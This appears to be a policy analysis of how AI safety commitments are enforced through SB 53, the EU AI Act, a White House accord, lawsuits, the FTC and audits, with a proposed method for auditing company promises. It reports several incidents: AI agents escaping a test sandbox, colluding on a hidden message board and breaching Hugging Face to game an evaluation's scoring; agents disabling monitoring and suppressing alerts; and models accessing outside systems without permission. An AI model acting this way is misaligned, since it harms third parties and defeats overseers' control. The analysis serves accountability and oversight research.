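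Developers that sign the Code's safety and security chapter promise to follow their own frameworks, and to continue developing or release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, but each developer defines what is acceptable. The Code calls for measurable risk tiers, which probably explains why OpenAI describes its cyber tiers as measurable. The public may see only part of a developer's framework. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework is the "publicly available summary" of the one it maintains under the Code.

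Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Neither American law lets an official order a recall. But the AI Act doesn't specify a test result at which the Commission must act.

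| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Must a company follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signs the Code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Who enforces it? | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general; the financial regulator for filings and fees | The European Commission |
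| Does it set a limit on capability or risk? | No | No | No |

### Which of a company's documents the law covers

A duty to follow "its own framework" covers only the document a company designates for that purpose, which may not be its best-known policy. For example, Anthropic explains in a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for dangers such as threats to human existence. It meets the requirements of laws that define the term with specific figures, such as SB 53, in "separate compliance frameworks".

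If Anthropic broke its promise to delay a highly capable model, California could not necessarily penalise it for violating its compliance framework. The attorney general would first have to show that the framework also contained the promise or incorporated it by reference. The same applies to the research threshold that Anthropic said in November it had met.

OpenAI similarly divides its commitments between two documents. It designates its Frontier Governance Framework under SB 53, but the rule about halting development of a Critical model appears only in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices, so a prosecutor could argue that the law also covers the halting rule. OpenAI would reply that it wrote the Frontier Governance Framework specifically to meet legal requirements and uses the Preparedness Framework to go beyond them.

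Companies have good reasons to keep two documents. A company may want to promise more than the law requires, and it will be more willing to do so if a mistake will not lead to a lawsuit. But as a result, both companies keep their strictest containment rules in the document that is harder to enforce.

The ban on misleading statements is broader than the duty to follow a framework, because it applies to anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, in any document. If Anthropic claimed that its filters against biological weapons were working when it knew they were not, it could be liable even if the claim appeared only in its voluntary policy. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

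### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement instead of a comparable law. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. It is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four parts:

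1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and use;
2. an internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The White House's voluntary AI safety accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Several of the companies already did some of what it covers, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A company that ignored the accord would face criticism, as it would for breaking any public promise.

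The accord had no deadlines until the companies agreed on some with the administration in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to hold a meeting of its independent board committee by then. Outsiders should be able to check easily whether a company has hired an auditor, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work.

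Neither the accord nor the timetable contains a threshold for capability or risk. The dates govern procedure, and the companies write the minimum standards themselves. The accord's one plain statement about containment is that companies should ensure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. A single confirmed break-in would show that a company had failed, so this statement is easier to check than most of the thresholds in the companies' policies. But the word "should" and the lack of a penalty make it unenforceable.

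Federal legislation does not look close. Duball reports that Trump still opposes it and that House Speaker Mike Johnson said the proposals from an earlier congressional task force had been "rendered obsolete" by technological progress. However, the signatories accepted that turning the accord into law may eventually make sense.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The accord's sentence about hacking follows a series of incidents. The most serious, in July 2026, tested the companies' existing promises. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but AI agents got out and broke into Hugging Face. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days.

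Several statements in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published only weeks earlier, cover events of this kind. The framework lists loss of control among the risks OpenAI manages, including a model "evading the controls" of its developer. OpenAI also writes that it tightly manages access to its frontier models, continuously monitors the environments they run in, and has teams ready to "mitigate and contain incidents".

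None of these statements includes a figure, so it is hard to say whether OpenAI broke them. A company can monitor an environment continuously, for example, and still take days to understand what it is seeing. If the framework had promised to stop any escape within an hour, a 60-hour intrusion would clearly have broken that promise. OpenAI could also question whether the framework applied, since it covers unreleased models only in some cases, namely those where the models might get around oversight. A prosecutor could answer that an escape from a test environment is such a case.

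SB 53's rules on reporting incidents also fit the break-in poorly, so the most prominent failure of containment so far may not have been reportable under California's law on catastrophic AI risk. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody has reported any of these. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to elicit it doesn't count. That exclusion might not apply, because the agents were taking a hacking test, not a test of whether they would deceive OpenAI. But a court would still have to decide whether they had used deception and how much it increased the risk.

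METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers, but Hugging Face's own investigation suggested that they were after the answers. Either way, the agents were trying to do well on a test, and nobody had asked them to attack another company. These findings about the agents' conduct do not settle whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care.

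### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without necessary safeguards and monitoring.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, which protects rights that a whole community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, and that it told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 to the public.

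The complaint also cites events after July. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta pointed to OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also cited the technical and independent reports it had published since the break-in and its stronger safeguards.

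| Statement | Source | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models under evaluation bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI's report of August 26 | Admitted |
| The agents accessed five customer datasets | Hugging Face | Finding by the victim |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | METR | Finding by an outside investigator |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times and disclosed 27 cases | California's complaint | Allegation about what OpenAI told investigators |
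| OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive | California's complaint | Allegation |
| OpenAI is a public nuisance | California's complaint | Allegation, and a legal question for the court |

OpenAI's reply is partly persuasive. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta has also disclosed an incident during testing. If careful companies keep having such accidents, a court may be less willing to find that OpenAI's safeguards were unreasonable. But other companies' accidents would not excuse deception if OpenAI told the public less than it knew.

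Bonta could have sought a penalty under SB 53 for breaking a framework, but the claims that Xinhua describes are based on older, more general laws, probably because those laws offer more remedies. SB 53 provides only a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking a framework, while Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. SB 53 may still matter, because a business practice that breaks another statute can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

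Bonta is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities he has sued. The total would depend mainly on how the court counts violations. If it treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person misled, and with a million misled users the total would be $5 billion.

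A court order would matter more for containment, because OpenAI could not amend it as it can amend a policy, and disobeying it would be contempt of court. A judge could, for example, forbid OpenAI to run cyber evaluations on any machine with a route to the internet until an outside examiner had inspected that machine. A settlement could impose the same restriction. Either could create a binding, quantitative rule on containment for one company, though the complaint is only weeks old and OpenAI may win.

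SB 53 gives private citizens no right to sue, but Duball describes a class action alleging that the break-in violated California's computer fraud law. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying that the agents acted on their own. If courts agree, a developer could be liable for what its agents do even if it never promised to contain them.

### Consumer protection and the FTC

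The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, may examine similar questions. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the CBS News story *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The story says the FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reported that the commission also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC has not announced a finding against either company.

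The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. To show deception, it must identify a statement or omission that would probably mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. It usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order that lasts up to 20 years, and each breach of that order can bring a fine of more than $50,000. In privacy cases, the FTC has used such orders to require regular outside assessments, and it could require the same of an AI company.

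Precise promises are the easiest to disprove, and so the easiest to enforce this way. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to remove the figures from its safety policy, and SB 53's duty to comply with a framework gives companies the same incentive. Legislators could correct this by requiring every framework to include thresholds that an outsider can measure.

### Statements to investors

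Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers could sue if the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, included an untrue statement of a material fact or left out something needed to make it accurate. They would not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

The sums can be far larger than those in SB 53. Suppose a company sells 50 million shares at $100 each after stating that outside examiners have approved its containment measures. If the statement is false and the price falls to $70, the buyers could claim up to $1.5 billion, less any part of the fall that had other causes. Anthropic's November statement that it had met its research threshold is therefore one of the few statements any company has made about its safety policy that could be very expensive if untrue.

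However, a company can protect itself by warning investors what might go wrong, and Anthropic has done so at length. Duball, citing Reuters, quotes its warning of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and its admission that models able to act on their own could increase the potential for harm. Anthropic has also reportedly told investors that it might rewrite its safety policy, so they will struggle to claim that a rewrite deceived them.

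Investors may not want containment. They can lose money if Anthropic delays a model or if a model escapes, and they have as much reason to complain in either case. Securities law requires Anthropic to be truthful about both risks but lets it choose which one to take.

### The antitrust suit

Competition law can discourage commitments. In September, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors. If rivals agree to make less of a product or improve it more slowly, customers get less for their money, and American courts treat many such agreements as illegal whatever the motive.

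The subscribers have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Similar statements by several executives are not enough, because each might have reached the same view independently. A company faces fairly little legal risk if it announces a 14-day waiting period for its own models and keeps to it whatever its rivals do. If four companies promised each other to wait 90 days, that promise would be evidence of an agreement. The features that would make a joint slowdown credible, such as a fixed period and a way to check compliance, would also make the agreement easier to prove in court.

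Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said they did not need to wait for one. The signatories of the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the administration's support may reassure them. But the Supreme Court held in 1940, in a case about oil prices, that informal encouragement from officials does not make an agreement between competitors lawful.

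Companies can lawfully ask legislators for the same restrictions, even jointly, because American antitrust law generally protects attempts to influence legislation. If Congress then required every developer to wait 90 days, none would need an agreement with its rivals. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust*, from November, most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but said they would welcome guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss.

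## What a fair audit of company policies would check

Three organisations have compared the companies' safety policies in detail, and their results differ because they measured different things.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks published by companies that signed the Seoul commitments. They work with SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit. Their 65 criteria come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation and fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it omits the subject and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. The study gives a reason for each of the 780 scores.

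Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the criteria describe what mature industries do, and nobody yet knows how to do some of it for AI. But most of the twelve companies could do much better by copying each other, since a company that adopted the best existing provision on each criterion would score 54%.

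All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept. Meta scored highest, at 22%, because it describes the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. OpenAI scored 16%, partly for its figures on severe harm. No company combined severity with probability, which the expected-harm models of Anterola and colleagues do. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for quantitative capability thresholds.

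Google DeepMind and xAI both rewrote their frameworks during the study. Google DeepMind's old threshold for automated research gave twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, while the new one refers only to "historical rates". xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues lowered the scores on the affected criteria but did not accuse either company of bad faith, since a company may have learned that its old rule was a poor one. They object that unless the company explains the change, outsiders cannot tell whether it is correcting a poor rule or weakening a commitment. They consider Anthropic's February rewrite a better example because Anthropic explained it at length. The praise for transparency is fair, but Anthropic still dropped its promise to pause, and an audit should record the explanation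 and the dropped promise separately.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts how many of the same twelve policies contain each of nine elements.

| Element | Policies that contain it |
| --- | --- |
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| A way of updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
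| Timing of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 |

These counts show which elements the companies regard as normal, but a policy can include an element and still address it poorly. All twelve policies count as covering accountability, yet their median governance score in SaferAI's study was 20%.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities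 grow* (2026) reported this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

The three reviews give different impressions of xAI, the company with the most explicit numbers. METR notes that xAI emphasises quantitative benchmarks far more than most of its rivals. Stelling and colleagues found that no company set a measurable limit for its safeguards against misuse, although xAI's ceiling of fewer than one answer per 20 restricted questions seems to be one. They may have treated it as a measure of the model's danger instead. The Future of Life Institute's panel thought that xAI's thresholds were in effect non-binding, because no procedure connected a breach to a decision about release. The framework's introduction partly supports the panel's view, since it describes the thresholds as ones that xAI "may utilize". A total score or grade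 cannot resolve these differences, so a reader needs to know the exact clause, what must happen when a model exceeds the number, and who decides.

### The limits of scoring documents

A company's conduct can be better or worse than its written policy. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI promised to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which companies usually do so. A company with strict practices and a short policy gets a lower score than it deserves. The Future of Life Institute also considers conduct in its index, but acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume their official reports are truthful. The index leaves out how much companies invest in protecting model weights, an important part of containment, because they rarely disclose it.

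SaferAI's study checks whether a company has described a process, but not how good the process is. A company could earn marks for having a capability threshold even if the threshold was far too high to catch a dangerous model.

Adding up the marks creates further problems. Because the four areas count equally, a company with perfect governance and nothing else would score 25%, enough for third place, without any rule about when to contain a model. Small differences in score also mean little. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but if all 65 criteria counted equally, moving three of them from 25% to 50% would add more than a percentage point. By the study's own account, the line between those two marks is not always sharp.

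### From documents to single promises

An auditor can avoid much of this by examining promises one at a time. The first step is to choose a cut-off date and collect every version of every relevant text up to that date.

The versions matter because companies replace them quickly. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and by July 2026 Anthropic had issued five more. As of May, Anthropic's policy page had marked-up comparisons for four revisions but not for version 3.0, which removed the pause. An auditor would have to make that comparison, though it might have been hard to read because the rewrite was so thorough.

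An audit should judge each decision by the policy text in force when it was made. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and the model's results on cyber tests exceeded thresholds in the company's draft framework. In August, xAI published the final version without those thresholds. An auditor who collected only the final version would miss the discrepancy. xAI could fairly reply that a draft is not a promise, and the auditor should record that too.

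The auditor then splits the texts into individual promises. For example, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, to cover all its publicly deployed models, and to describe them as they were no more than 30 days before the report. These are three separate promises because a company could publish on time but leave out a model. The auditor fills in a form with twelve entries for each promise. The table applies this form to four real clauses.

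| Entry | OpenAI's containment playbooks | Google DeepMind's "severe scale" level for weapons | Anthropic's doubling threshold | Anthropic's 14-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actor | US government | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Scope | Dangerous systems already released | Models that help people with low to medium resources | AI progress as a whole | New models that advance the frontier |
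| Trigger | Not defined | Added expected harm at severe scale | Faster progress, plausibly due to automation | End of training |
| Value | None | None | Double the earlier pace | 14 days |
| Measurement method | None | Early-warning tests, but no method for expected harm | None fixed | None stated |
| Required action | Write coordinated plans | Make a safety case | Carry out a five-part plan | Keep the model out of capabilities research |
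| Deadline | None | Before general release | None for most of the plan | Wait begins at once |
| Decision-maker | Not stated | Internal governance body | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic |
| Exceptions | None stated | May compare added risk with competitors' | May revise some goals in the plan | Safety research |
| Amendment rule | None | Internal bodies review updates | Board approves after consulting the Trust | None; it is a trial |
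| Outside check | None | Optional | Outside review in some cases; yearly check of procedure | None promised |
| Consequence of a breach | None | None in the framework | None in the policy | None stated |

OpenAI's playbooks are excluded at the first entry because the actor is the government. The clause belongs on a separate list of policy proposals, so that reviewers don't credit OpenAI with a commitment or criticise it for being vague or failing to follow through.

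Google DeepMind's clause has an entry in almost every row, but it gives no value for severe harm and no way to calculate one. An auditor could confirm that a safety case exists and that the governance body approved it before release, but nobody outside the company could show that a model without a safety case should have had one.

Anthropic's doubling threshold has the opposite weakness, because it gives a clear value but leaves the method open. METR's wide range of estimates shows how much the choice of method matters. The auditor should therefore record that the clause contains a number and, separately, that two competent people could apply it to the same evidence and reach different conclusions.

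The 14-day wait is the easiest of the four measures to check, but its last three rows are almost empty and it doesn't appear in Anthropic's policy. SaferAI's study reasonably covered only frameworks, because companies differ greatly in how much else they publish. But an auditor who did the same would miss the 14-day wait, the most precise containment measure of the four. A better audit would collect the same kinds of document from every company, including signed essays and legal filings, and note which kind each promise comes from.

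Finally, the auditor compares each promise with what the company did and marks it as kept, broken, not yet due, not triggered or impossible to tell. The auditor should publish the "impossible to tell" results too. If an auditor cannot tell whether a company has kept most of its containment promises, readers need to know that as much as they need to know about a breach. The 14-day wait is probably not yet due, since Anthropic has postponed pretraining of its next generation until January, but a model already in later stages of training could make it due sooner.

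### Rules for a fair comparison

Every company should face the same tests, but an auditor can still explain differences in circumstances. The Future of Life Institute, for example, gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies by American and European publishing habits. The explanation should go in a note beside the result, though, because adjusting the test would make the results impossible to compare.

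A precise condition deserves credit even if it contains no threshold. Amazon scored highest for containment measures in SaferAI's study, with 74%, partly because it names its encryption standards, which an inspector can check on a server. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 50% for quantitative containment thresholds because the company's framework refers to RAND's security levels. Those levels are useful, but they are numbered descriptions of the attackers a company can resist, not measurements. An auditor should treat them as qualitative conditions and ask how the company would demonstrate that it had reached one.

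Companies should not lose marks for admitting failures. Suppose two companies have each made 40 promises. The first discloses enough for an auditor to check all 40, and the auditor finds five breaches. The second discloses enough to check only four, and the auditor finds two breaches. The second company may therefore have broken anywhere from two to 38 of its promises, and publishing that range gives it a reason to disclose more. Publishing only the number of breaches found would make it look better than the first company, which would then have a reason to disclose less.

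The auditor should also show each company its draft results, allow a fixed time for a reply, and publish the reply next to the finding. The company may supply evidence that changes a mark, but it should not be able to veto one. If it does not reply, the mark should stay the same. Many companies would probably not take part, since only five of the nine in the Future of Life Institute's index answered its survey.

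Nobody should assess a policy they helped to write, because readers then have to wonder whether the assessment was fair. SaferAI contributed to the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company, which then came third in SaferAI's study. Stelling and colleagues disclosed this, and nothing suggests that they favoured G42.

### Measuring agreement between coders

Even with a good form, people will read some clauses differently. METR lists eight policies that give conditions for halting development and does not include xAI's, but Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 50% on the same subject, tied for the highest score. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", and reasonable people could disagree about whether that counts as a condition for halting development.

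Stelling and colleagues tried to limit such differences. One researcher scored three of the areas and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This probably improved the scores, but reviewers who have seen a score may be inclined to accept it. The process also doesn't measure how often two people would agree without consulting each other. For that, two coders have to fill in the form independently before comparing answers.

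Suppose two coders judge whether a measured value determines what the company must do in each of 50 clauses, and they agree on 42 (84%). They would agree on some clauses by chance, especially if one answer is much more common. If each coder answers "no" for 36 clauses and "yes" for 14, they would both answer "no" by chance 0.72 × 0.72 of the time and both answer "yes" 0.28 × 0.28 of the time, or about 60% in total.

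Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

κ = (0.84 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.6

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers usually describe 0.6 as moderate. That level is good enough for a first attempt, but the coders should discuss the eight disputed clauses, tighten the instructions and code a fresh batch. With only 50 clauses, the 95% confidence interval is also wide, from roughly 0.35 to 0.85.

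The correction matters a great deal for these policies because so few clauses contain a deciding number. If each coder had answered "no" for 45 of the 50 clauses, chance alone would produce 82% agreement, and the same 42 matching answers would give a kappa of only about 0.11. The coders would agree on 84% of the clauses but rarely on which ones contain a deciding number, which is what the audit is meant to find out. They should therefore publish the kappa for each entry on the form, along with the disputed clauses, so that readers can judge for themselves.

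### What requires access to the company

Outsiders can check when policies were published, how their wording changed and, for released models, some test scores, but they cannot see when staff first used a new model, which machines hold its weights or how many times an agent has escaped from a test. California alleges that OpenAI did not disclose most of its incidents, so public records could be far less complete than companies' internal ones.

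Embedded evaluators could close part of this gap. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face. The Future of Life Institute's panel had complained that Anthropic had no independent audit, but the panel's evidence ended four months before METR's access began.

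Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes some of what the evaluators will monitor. It proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic has published its own figures for all three, and the evaluators will have access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This improves on reviewing a finished report because the evaluators could find a problem the company left out.

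The evaluators could also check the 14-day wait. Suppose 5% of the company's capabilities research jobs during one waiting period used the new model in breach of the rule. An evaluator who inspected 60 jobs at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If Anthropic chose the 60 jobs, the chance could be zero. So the evaluators' right to choose which records they inspect matters as much as the number they may inspect.

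Independence is harder to judge. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Its policy also excludes people with family or romantic ties to its staff from formal reviews of its Risk Reports. An auditor should ask whether Accenture earns money by selling services based on Anthropic's models. METR devised the kind of policy that Anthropic adopted, and a METR staff member reviewed an early draft of version 3.0. That experience makes METR well qualified to judge a model's risks, but someone else should judge whether the policy is well designed.

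METR also depends on Anthropic for access and does not fully control what it publishes. For its assessment of Anthropic's research in October, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent redaction, because readers know where the gaps are. But METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid, and much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers must therefore trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see.

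Anthropic's arrangement with embedded evaluators is currently another voluntary measure. The evaluators would be more useful to an audit if Anthropic guaranteed their access for a fixed term and promised to publish the reason if that access ended early. The auditors that six companies have agreed to hire by December 31 could do similar work elsewhere if their contracts give them similar access.

Anthropic's annual outside review is narrower. Its policy says the review focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", and the clause does not require Anthropic to publish the results. Stelling and colleagues still gave Anthropic 75% for outside auditing, one of the highest marks for that criterion, but noted that such a review does not assess whether the company's controls work. OpenAI does not promise an audit of whether it follows its framework.

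A procedural review is useful because missed deadlines and missing signatures can be early signs that a company has stopped taking its policy seriously, but it may focus on the least important failures. In its 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic reported that it had finished some tests three days late, which broke a clear rule but probably did no harm. It also reported that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. This could have made a dangerous model look safe, although Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low.

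An outside reviewer who checked only procedure could confirm in November that the right people had signed the determination on automated research, but not that it was correct. To assess outcomes, reviewers would have to repeat some of the tests with stronger techniques and try to get a model out of its containment environment.
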